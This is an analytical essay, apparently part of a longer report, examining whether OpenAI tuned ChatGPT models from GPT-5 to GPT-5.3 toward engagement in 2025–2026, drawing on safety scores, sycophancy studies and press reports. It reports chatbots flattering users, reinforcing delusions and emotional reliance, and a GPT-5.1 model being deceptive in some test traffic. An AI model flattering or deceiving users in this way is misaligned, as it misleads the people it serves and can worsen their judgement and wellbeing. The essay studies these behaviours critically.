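Altman justified this by saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most restrictions. He had some basis, since the version released on 3 October did far better than the August one on OpenAI's own mental-health tests. But GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations, which are common among people who treat a chatbot as a friend. The company also had not yet determined how erotica might affect users, and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it would put the question to a new council of outside experts.

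Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) suggests that allowing erotica could help OpenAI sign up paying subscribers, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that some critics called the change a crude bid for engagement. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) notes that competitors including xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. The plan also seemed to conflict with a remark Altman had made two months earlier. Brown's *OpenAI’s Erotica Experiment Won’t Last* recounts that when an interviewer asked him for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning, Altman mentioned things that could "juice growth or revenue" but would be misaligned with what ChatGPT should be.

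The November investor call gives the critics some support. TBPN Digest reports the plan to relax restrictions for adults together with Friar's admission, and infers that the company thought the restrictions were reducing engagement. If Friar herself offered the plan as the remedy, OpenAI was justifying it to investors in terms of usage and to the public in terms of freedom. The digest is not detailed enough to show whether she did. Both motives could also be genuine, since a company can believe that adults should decide for themselves and still be pleased that the policy is good for business.

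The known dates don't support the idea that the post was a response to the Code Orange. The Times describes the post first and the alert afterwards, but doesn't give a day for the alert. If Turley declared it after 14 October, it can't have caused the post.

The alert is very unlikely to have started work on the new version, even if it was sent in the first days of October, because Altman expected to release that version within weeks and OpenAI had already begun making GPT-5 warmer in August. The alert might have made the project more urgent. The same worry about users may also have prompted both the post and the alert, but their falling in the same month doesn't show this, since Altman could have been continuing the earlier work while Turley reacted to Gemini.

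OpenAI postponed the adult-content plan to the first quarter of 2026 and then dropped it. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, an AFP story that draws on the Financial Times, reports that some employees had doubted whether the plan fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors had worried about the damage to its reputation relative to any commercial gain. Gus Hurwitz, a law and technology scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026) that he would see the reversal first as "a pure business decision", because OpenAI did not want to alarm potential investors. If he is right, the need for investment that pushed OpenAI to find more users also led it to abandon a feature that might have attracted some.

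## November 2025 to February 2026: warmer models and the "code red"

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, apparently the more likeable model that Altman had promised a month earlier. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, as "warmer by default and more conversational". It said users had clearly told it that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart.

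Altman had said in October that ChatGPT would act like a friend "only if you want it". OpenAI partly kept to this, since users had to choose the chattiest style themselves. But ChatGPT also became warmer by default, and Turley had said in August that most people use only the default model.

Users could choose among eight styles. Default, Friendly, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical were updated or renamed versions of styles OpenAI had offered since August, and Professional, Candid and Quirky were new. OpenAI also began testing separate controls for warmth, brevity and emojis. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed previously. This time OpenAI let paying users keep GPT-5 for three months.

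The examples in the announcement give some idea of what "warmer" meant. In one, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people "probably" didn't, explained that people overestimate how much others notice, and recommended a stain-remover pen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, answered that nobody did, told the user that such moments make them more likeable, and praised their resilience.

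Someone who feels embarrassed may well prefer the second answer, and it does no harm, but it is less honest because the model knew nothing about the people in the meeting. GPT-5 had complimented the user too, so the answers differ only in degree. OpenAI presumably picked the example to show the new tone at its best.

### Emotional reliance in the warmer model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy score, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-5 three months earlier. It does have results for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion or mania, which OpenAI labels "mental health". The table gives the chat models' share of acceptable answers, along with results from two later cards.

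| OpenAI's safety document | Chat model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5, 15 August version | 68.8% | 25.1% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October version | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | 83.2% |
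| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 95.2% | 100% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Only scores from the same document are comparable. In October, OpenAI scored the August version at 50.7% for emotional reliance, and about two weeks later it scored the same version at 68.8%. It had warned that these new tests might change. For the March document, it replaced fixed dialogues with simulated conversations and counted every reply, not just the last one.

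OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant's results a slight regression from the October version. Unacceptable answers rose from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance and roughly doubled on mental health. The test cases are deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary use would be far lower, but a fourfold increase in a small rate could still affect many people in a product with some 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI also looked for such answers in A/B tests with real users. For GPT-5.1 Instant, these tests showed a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Emotional reliance was the only one of the three areas OpenAI examined this way (the third was self-harm) in which the warmer chat model did worse by both methods. One would expect extra warmth to cause trouble there, but the results don't prove that it did, because OpenAI also changed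 other things, including how well the model follows instructions. GPT-5.1 Thinking also became warmer, and it did clearly better on emotional reliance in the A/B tests.

Outsiders can't examine the tests. Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what they cover beyond the category names. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a review on the forum LessWrong, noted the decline but also that the model remained well ahead of the August version. "Glazes" is slang for flattering someone excessively, so the reviewer evidently thought GPT-5.1 did this, though that is one experienced user's judgement rather than a measurement.

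### Was GPT-5.1 a response to the daily-user goal?

OpenAI does not mention a usage goal in the announcement or the safety document. OpenAI (2026) wrote in January that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor. The Times reported the October goal but not that it led to GPT-5.1.

The evidence linking the daily-user goal to the warmer model is circumstantial. OpenAI released a model meant to be more enjoyable within about six weeks of Turley's reported complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. But OpenAI had been making GPT-5 warmer since August, before the goal was set.

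User complaints and growth aren't really competing explanations, because a company worries about complaints partly out of fear that people will leave. It would help to know how OpenAI chose among candidate versions of GPT-5.1. The company ran A/B tests before the launch and published some of the safety results, but it didn't report whether people came back more often or whether that affected the choice.

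There is also some evidence that OpenAI was trying to limit attachment. On 27 October, about two weeks before the launch, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone regards ChatGPT as a companion. Judging by the emotional-reliance scores, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse at this than the model it replaced.

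### The code red memo

Altman sent his "code red" memo on 1 December, less than three weeks after GPT-5.1 came out. He wanted OpenAI to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues describe this as taking a side in an internal dispute over whether to pursue popularity with ordinary consumers or "research greatness". According to reports of the memo, OpenAI would also delay advertising, give users more personalisation, and aim to lead LM Arena's public ranking of chatbots.

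Delaying advertising gave up some short-term revenue, so the memo wasn't simply about money. The delay still fits a plan to build the audience first, since adverts earn more when more people see them. The LM Arena aim is more relevant to the model itself, because a developer can move up that ranking by making answers more pleasing as well as by making them more accurate or clearer.

The Journal focused most on Altman's call for "better use of user signals". It interpreted this as a call to make more use of one-click feedback and similar data, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also considerably increased the number of daily users. According to the Journal, Altman now believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could get the benefits.

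In December, the chief executive asked for a change in how OpenAI used a kind of data already shown to affect both the number of daily users and the model's manner. This is the closest reported link between the wish for growth and a particular training method. The October goal was only a number, which staff could have pursued by fixing a slow app.

Still, the quoted phrase is five words long, and "better" need not mean "more". OpenAI could use the same data better by filtering out votes for flattery, or by learning which users want short answers. The second, a form of personalisation, would help people who dislike the average user's taste, but it could also produce a model that flatters mainly the people who respond to flattery. That would be harder to notice than the April update because those people would be the least likely to complain. The reporters describe Altman's belief about the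 worst effects but don't quote him on it.

OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. That is probably true, but it was also true in April, when OpenAI had expert testers, safety evaluations and A/B tests but still released HH. The important question is whose judgment OpenAI follows when users like a model and the experts don't. After April, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but its reply to the Journal gave no example of this happening.

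Executives have also played down the code red, describing such alerts as routine. The record partly supports them, since this was at least the third reported alert of 2025, after the Code Oranges of spring and October. An alert is therefore weaker evidence of a crisis than the name suggests. But if alerts were routine, the pressure behind the two that concerned competition for users was also routine to some extent.

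### GPT-5.2 and the promised personality

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. The Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time, but executives went ahead. It did not link the request to flattery, so this was not a repeat of the dispute over HH. Ten days is far too short to train such a model, so the code red could have affected the release date and perhaps some final adjustments, but it could hardly have changed the model's basic character.

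OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 mainly for work. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, another LessWrong review, notes the emphasis on GDPval, a test in which judges compare a model's output on professional tasks with a human's. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. Better results on tasks such as making spreadsheets might bring office workers back every day, but OpenAI employees had told The Information that most ChatGPT users no longer seemed to care about gains in intelligence.

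The safety results were mixed. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the chat model, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave acceptable answers in 99.5% of the mental-health cases, up from 88.3%. Its score on emotional reliance barely changed, while the reasoning model's rose from 78.5% to 95.5%. The chat model got worse on harassment and hateful content, and its score for resisting attempts to trick it into breaking the rules fell from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI attributed some of the errors in that last test to faulty grading. The chat model also refused fewer requests for sexualised text, and OpenAI added separate safeguards to compensate. The tests most closely related to users' attachment to the chatbot show no sign of damage from haste.

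According to the Journal, another model with a better personality was due in January. OpenAI's release notes list no new chat model that month, but they also omit the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so this is weak evidence that none appeared. The notes do contain a series of changes to ChatGPT's tone:

- On 22 January, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality "more conversational".
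- On 10 February, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone".
- On 3 March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer refusals and caveats.
- On 16 March, it cut back "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…".

The January change came just within the eight weeks, which ended on 26 January. GPT-5.3 Instant better fits the promise of a new model with an improved personality, but if it was the promised model, it was more than a month late.

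In the launch post for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe", make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions and say things like "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3 Instant's answer as an improvement. It drops that opening but still seems to reassure the user further down, with a heading about dating being harder for "high-quality people" and a later one telling the user that they might not be the problem.

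From February, OpenAI was mostly removing things that users found overbearing, so it doesn't seem to have been simply adding warmth to bring people back. But a company that wanted more daily users might make the same changes, since an irritating chatbot drives people away.

A suggestion at the end of an answer can be helpful, but a teaser such as "You'll never believe…" is worded like clickbait and serves mainly to get another reply. OpenAI hasn't explained why ChatGPT wrote these teasers. Training on user reactions could have produced them if people tend to respond to such lines, but so could imitation of the many web pages written this way. OpenAI reduced them within two weeks of the launch, which it would have had little reason to do if extra replies had been its main goal.

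Two other changes show how broad the term "user signals" can be. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened its reasoning model's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February "based on testing". Shorter thinking can make answers worse, but this influence of user preference had nothing to do with flattery. OpenAI also put user feedback to good use by testing GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. False claims in its answers fell by 22.5% when it could search the web and by 9.6% when it could not.

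### Did sycophancy rise or fall?

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy with both fixed prompts and A/B tests, but then published no sycophancy score in the safety documents for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, or in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). It could apparently still measure behaviour in A/B tests, because the December document reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning model was deceptive in 1.6% of test traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1's. Deception here includes inventing facts and sounding more confident than the model's reasoning justifies, but not excessive agreement.

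OpenAI may have kept measuring sycophancy privately, but published scores would have been especially useful for these models because it had made them warmer, partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o. The emotional-reliance tests are no substitute, because a model can praise a bad business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

Most independent measurements don't cover these models, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the earlier GPT-5. In long ChatGPT conversations designed to draw out delusions, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. OpenAI was therefore adding warmth to a model that still agreed too readily in such conversations.

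*DelusionEval* (2026) measures behaviours linked to delusions. Delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March 2026 reasoning model. Sycophancy returned to about 21%, close to its GPT-4 Turbo level. The results are good evidence of improvement over the whole period, but they leave out every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3, so sycophancy could have fallen with GPT-5, risen with GPT-5.1 and fallen again. GPT-5.4 also wasn't the chat model most people used.

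One study that does include GPT-5.2, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found that every model it tested gave more considerations for a participant's view than against it. Sycophancy rose slightly across models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in seven if there were no real trend). The trend covers many developers, so it doesn't show how sycophancy changed across OpenAI's successive models. Averaged together, the study's baseline chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were more sycophantic than about 65% of the models, but GPT-4o might account for most of that result.

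The answer also depends on how researchers ask. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-4o and GPT-5 each agreed 8 percentage points less often when asked the leading question, and GPT-5.4 agreed 18 points less often. On this test, newer models seem more resistant to pressure.

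But a later model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often when the user first said they had settled on the name, although the user's preference was the same in both cases. Parikh concludes that models may be responding to the form of the question, and that the problem could seem solved on a fixed test when the model still gives in to users who phrase things differently. The same caution applies to OpenAI's score for GPT-5, and would apply to any score for GPT-5.1. His GPT series, too, omits GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3.

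No published measurement therefore shows whether the warmer models flattered people more than GPT-5 did. OpenAI could have answered much of that question by publishing results from a test it already had.

### Growth returns in February

In February 2026, Altman reportedly told employees in an internal message that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Its weekly users had risen from 700 million in early August to about 900 million in early December, an average of 6.5% a month. Growth above 10% would have been much faster, and would have seemed to justify the code red.

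The public totals give some reason for caution about Altman's 10% growth figure. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in February, little more than the 899 million reported for the start of December. Two months of 10% growth would have brought the total to almost 1.09 billion. "More than 900 million" could understate the total, but probably not by that much. Altman may have meant only the most recent month, or a different measure such as daily users.

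The time of year could have raised the growth rate. ChatGPT's daily users had also stalled over the previous winter's holidays, and growth will look unusually high in a month that begins in such a lull and ends with people back at school and work. OpenAI had also released new models and revised ChatGPT's tone during these months, so the figure can't show whether warmth contributed. Altman's message, which cited a growth rate as good news two months after he called for better use of user signals, is better evidence of what he thought staff would want to hear.

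### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-4o had the most devoted users, and insiders had credited it with large jumps in daily users. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to keep the model if it valued attachment above everything else.

OpenAI gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o: it had improved personality and creative help in newer models, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits over harm to users in the announcement. Safety and legal risk may well have contributed, but OpenAI publicly justified the decision by usage, which Altman had said in August would decide how long older models stayed.

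The 0.1% figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If subscribers still made up about 5% of users, as they had the previous summer, perhaps 2% of them chose GPT-4o on a given day, and they had to select it over a newer default.

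Even so, OpenAI was risking very little. On Similarweb's estimate of ChatGPT's daily audience, 0.1% is about 250,000 people. If all of them had left for good, OpenAI would have lost 2% of the daily users it reportedly hoped to gain in October. At $20 a month each, their subscriptions would have been worth about $60 million a year, less than 0.5% of the company's annualised revenue in August 2025. TechRadar's *Time to cancel OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* (2026) describes the anger that followed, but no figures show how many people cancelled.

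The retirement is evidence against the crudest version of the engagement theory, in which OpenAI would keep any product that people can't stop using. It is only weak evidence of what the company would do if being honest or protecting users' wellbeing risked losing a large share of its audience. The first removal, in August 2025, was a harder test because GPT-4o was then the default for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI partly reversed it within days.

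OpenAI gave notice this time, as Turley had promised, but only 15 days, compared with three months for GPT-5. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could keep using it in their own software, so OpenAI had not ruled out all use of the model.

By then OpenAI had also tried to carry over what people liked about GPT-4o. It told the remaining GPT-4o users that they could choose the Friendly style and turn up the warmth and enthusiasm in the newer models. Someone who missed being told they were right could probably get some of that back, but it is impossible to tell how much without a sycophancy score for those models at those settings.

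## 2026: the missed user target and the dispute over what ChatGPT is optimised for

OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Some people inside OpenAI worried that it might struggle to pay for its infrastructure.

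OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", neither of which is a denial that the target existed or that OpenAI missed it. SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026) notes that Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% that day, and shares in AMD, which had a large chip deal with OpenAI, fell 11%. A shortfall in OpenAI's users and revenue now worried investors in other companies, which gives some idea of the pressure on OpenAI to keep both rising.

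Three months later, Stephanie Palazzolo and Erin Woo reported in The Information that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after the target date. They relied on information OpenAI shared internally, so the Journal's sources are not the only evidence for the target. They also pointed out that ChatGPT was still one of the fastest internet applications to reach that size, and perhaps the fastest.

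### Why the billion came late

The target was ambitious, but growth also slowed. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early December 2025 and had been adding 11 or 12 million a week since the spring. At that pace, it would have ended the year about 50 million short of the target and reached a billion around the end of January. Reaching a billion took roughly six months longer than that. CTV News reported 900 million in late February, hardly more than in December.

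The delay casts further doubt on Altman's reported claim in February that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month, at least if he meant weekly users. At that rate, ChatGPT would have passed a billion weekly users by early April.

OpenAI's announcement of a billion users used a different count, so it couldn't show that ChatGPT had reached the old target. The company wrote that its models "now reach more than one billion active users". According to CTV News, that total covers all OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex, so it would include people who used only Codex. The quoted sentence also gives no time period for "active", which could mean daily, weekly or monthly use, and a monthly count can be much higher than a weekly one.

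ChatGPT reached the target soon afterwards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August and had 1.2 billion by late September. In *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz quotes Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, as saying "the growth is just going big".

| When in 2026 | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
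|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | 900 million | ChatGPT, weekly | CTV News |
| July | nearly 1 billion | ChatGPT, weekly | The Information |
| Summer | over 1 billion | all OpenAI products, period not stated | CTV News |
| August | over 1 billion | ChatGPT, weekly | The Free Press Journal |
| Late September | 1.2 billion | ChatGPT, weekly | The Free Press Journal |

The weekly total grew by about 2% a month from February to August and then by nearly 10% a month. The start of the school year probably helped, but it is unlikely to account for all of the faster growth, because outside estimates showed ChatGPT's daily users stalling at the same point in 2025. A later report, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), still gives the total as 1.2 billion. Growth may have slowed again, or OpenAI may have repeated its last announced figure.

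### Whether OpenAI met the daily goal

These figures don't include a count of daily users, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI met its reported goal of 5% more daily users by the end of 2025. It could have done so despite missing its weekly target, which required a much larger percentage increase. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in early October, so reaching a billion by New Year meant adding 25% in under three months.

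If OpenAI had met both goals exactly, starting from October's figures, its average weekly user would have been active on 16% fewer days (1.05 / 1.25 = 0.84). A company would be unlikely to plan for that. Perhaps OpenAI's managers had privately given up on the billion-user goal by October and chose a daily goal they thought they could reach.

OpenAI could easily have missed one goal and met the other. Weekly users rose 12% between early October and early December, so daily users would have risen 5% even if people had used ChatGPT on about 6% fewer days. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that daily users were at a record high, but even a 1% rise would have set a record.

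Applying the 5% to an outside estimate of daily users could give the wrong number, because the percentage may refer to a different starting figure. Investors made this kind of mistake about OpenAI's revenue in 2026, according to Business Today. They believed annualised revenue had reached about $40 billion in August, so when OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they calculated a new total of roughly $70 billion. The actual figure in September was about $50 billion.

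### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how it built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next, she wrote that she did not consider adverts immoral but objected to OpenAI's strategy. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, she argued, and advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands.

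She wrote that OpenAI's principles forbid it to optimise for engagement solely to sell more advertising, but "it has been reported that the company already optimises for daily active users anyway". She added that it probably did so by encouraging the model to flatter people.

Hitzig had worked at OpenAI, but she attributes the first half of this sentence to published reports and qualifies the second with "likely", so it isn't testimony about what she saw there. She may have known more and felt unable to disclose it, or her work may have had little to do with training ChatGPT's manner. Either way, the essay is good evidence that a former researcher found the reports believable, but it is not a new source for them.

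Her wording also goes a little further than the main reports. "Optimises for daily active users" could suggest that engineers trained the model directly on return visits. But the Times described a goal and a release decision, and the Journal described training on users' choices between answers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* drops the qualifications and states as fact that OpenAI is optimising for metrics like engagement and making the chatbot more flattering "despite internal warnings". Someone who read only that summary might think an insider had independently confirmed the Times report, when she was probably relying on it.

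Hitzig's argument about the future doesn't depend on those reports. She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones might not, because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override them. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned both commitments. The comparison is fair as a warning, although OpenAI, with 100 million paying subscribers, depends less on advertising than Facebook did.

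One remedy she proposed was a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for advertising and what it tells users. She also suggested making businesses subsidise free access and putting people's data under the control of a trust or cooperative. These remedies would limit what advertisers could exploit, but the board would have no say over which metrics OpenAI uses to choose a model, so OpenAI could still release whichever version brought the most people back.

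### What OpenAI rules out

About three weeks before Hitzig resigned, OpenAI set out its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company said that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and that adverts would not influence them. It also said it would never sell users' data to advertisers and would always offer a way to avoid adverts. Under "long-term value", it wrote: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

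OpenAI's statement about time spent is compatible with a goal for daily users, even a much bigger one, because a daily count does not measure how long people stay. If OpenAI persuaded people to spread the same total time over more days, the daily count would rise. Critics are therefore mistaken to treat the reported 5% goal as proof that OpenAI lied about time spent.

But most people who read that a company doesn't optimise for time spent would probably think it isn't trying to make them use the product more. OpenAI made no promise about how many days people use ChatGPT or how many messages they send, either in the principle or in its August 2025 statement, so both can be accurate and still give people the wrong impression.

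The gap matters more because of how the adverts work. In the tests, OpenAI planned to put them at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, so the number it can show depends mainly on how many suitable questions people ask. Someone who spends an hour reading one long answer gives OpenAI one place for an advert, while someone who visits five times to ask about shoes, hotels and recipes gives it at least five. Such a business would therefore lose fairly little advertising revenue by giving up time spent as a goal.

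OpenAI limited the adverts in ways that should reduce the worst risks. It would not show them to people it believed were under 18, near subjects such as health, mental health and politics, or on its more expensive plans. Under these rules, a lonely person's long conversation about their depression should earn the company no advertising revenue, though it could still bring that person back the next day, when they might also ask about a product and be shown an advert.

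OpenAI's more general answer to its critics is that it aims for "healthy engagement", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told them that OpenAI builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals", and that it also tracks whether users return, because this shows that the product is useful. The word "healthy" implies that some engagement is unhealthy, and a count of returning users can't distinguish the two.

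### Does coming back show that ChatGPT is useful?

Return visits are quite good evidence that ChatGPT as a whole is useful. If hundreds of millions of people keep opening an app that they could quickly replace with a competitor's, most of them are probably getting something worthwhile from it.

Return visits are much worse evidence about which of two versions is more useful, and OpenAI reportedly used them to compare versions in April 2025. The final candidates in such a trial have similar abilities, so small differences in manner can decide which one people return to. Suppose, for example, that 500 out of 1,000 people come back to version A the next day. Version B's slightly worse answers drive away five of them, but its flattery brings back 15 others. B then has 510 people returning, 2% more than A and a large step towards a 5% goal, although it is less useful.

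Flattery does seem to have this effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. They then compared the effects of sycophantic and less sycophantic replies in two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

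After talking to the sycophantic version, participants were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is close to a direct counterexample to OpenAI's inference, because participants preferred the model that gave them worse advice.

The study measured people's stated intentions straight after a conversation, and some of them might never have returned. OpenAI's trial of HH recorded whether people came back, but HH differed from the other versions in more than flattery, so the trial could not isolate the effect of flattery. Each result makes the other more convincing. The Chai experiment of 2023, which raised retention by selecting replies that kept users talking, also shows that a chatbot's replies can change how often people return.

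Dependence is harder to study. The 2024 research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included a survey of more than 4,000 users, but the survey can only show a correlation, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different kinds of conversation. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so its main finding is also a correlation. People who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the random assignment doesn't show which caused which.

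The conditions the researchers did assign had small, mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice seemed to help at first, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. Testing whether frequent use does harm would require encouraging some people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT less. OpenAI could do this easily, for example by varying how often it suggests a break.

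The correlation between heavy use and loneliness still weakens the argument that people's return to ChatGPT shows it is useful, whichever causes the other. If ChatGPT makes some people lonelier, their visits are partly a symptom of harm. If lonely people use it more, their visits reflect their loneliness more than the quality of its answers. Their return would be good evidence of usefulness only if ChatGPT relieved their loneliness, and the heaviest users' poor results give no sign that it does.

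How much this matters depends on what people use ChatGPT for. Someone who asks for a train time or a recipe soon finds out whether the answer was good, so a return visit is some evidence that it was. Flattery is most likely to work when people can't check the answer, such as when they ask whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

OpenAI's recent growth seems to include a lot of use for questions whose answers people can check. Fry told Kantrowitz that two years earlier people had come to ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and coding, and that they now increasingly looked up people, places and products. He put the volume of these search-like questions at about a fifth of Google's, though OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison, and an older outside estimate gave 12%. Flattery is unlikely to be what draws people to ChatGPT to look up facts such as opening hours.

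The share of work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts also fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, which cites OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 anonymised conversations. Axios raises the possibility that people now treat ChatGPT as "a buddy rather than a coworker". That may be true of some people, but non-work messages can also be practical, such as requests for recipes, and office workers may have moved their work to accounts that their employers pay for.

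Paying for ChatGPT is a better sign that it is useful than returning to it, since a monthly bill gives people a reason to ask whether it is worth the money. By dpa-AFX's figures, at least 8% of weekly users now pay, up from about 5% in July 2025, although some of the increase must come from Go, a plan that costs only $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI had predicted that people it helped would subscribe long term, but Bloomberg Law reported that the cancellation rate remained a problem in 2026. Payment is also an imperfect test of usefulness, because the people most attached to GPT-4o were paying for it. After August 2025, they could keep using it only if they paid.

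### Engagement within safety limits

A franker defence of OpenAI would accept that it tries to increase engagement but say that it does so within safety limits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the company in much this way, as looking for the setting that will "attract more users without sending them spiraling". This seems more plausible than saying that OpenAI doesn't care about user numbers or that it cares about nothing else, and it fits how large companies usually work.

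The company would be choosing the version of ChatGPT that brings back the most users while keeping measured harm below some limit. If a trait such as warmth brings people back but also adds a little harm, the best choice under these rules is to increase the trait until harm reaches the limit. The safety limit would then work as a target, and models would probably score somewhat worse on safety than they could. Such a policy might produce GPT-5.1 Instant's slightly lower scores on emotional reliance, but OpenAI changed too many other things at once for those scores to be strong evidence.

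The other, more serious consequence is that the limit only restrains harms that somebody measures. In April 2025 OpenAI's release tests did not include sycophancy, so choosing the version people preferred could make ChatGPT more sycophantic without breaching the limit. OpenAI now measures emotional reliance and signs of delusion before a release, but a model that encourages someone to stay angry with a friend could still pass both tests.

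The reply that every consumer product works like this is partly true. A restaurant also wants people to come back, and it salts the food within the limits of hygiene law. But diners know roughly what salt tastes like, whereas the participants who preferred the sycophantic chatbot thought they were getting better advice.

### What the lawsuits allege

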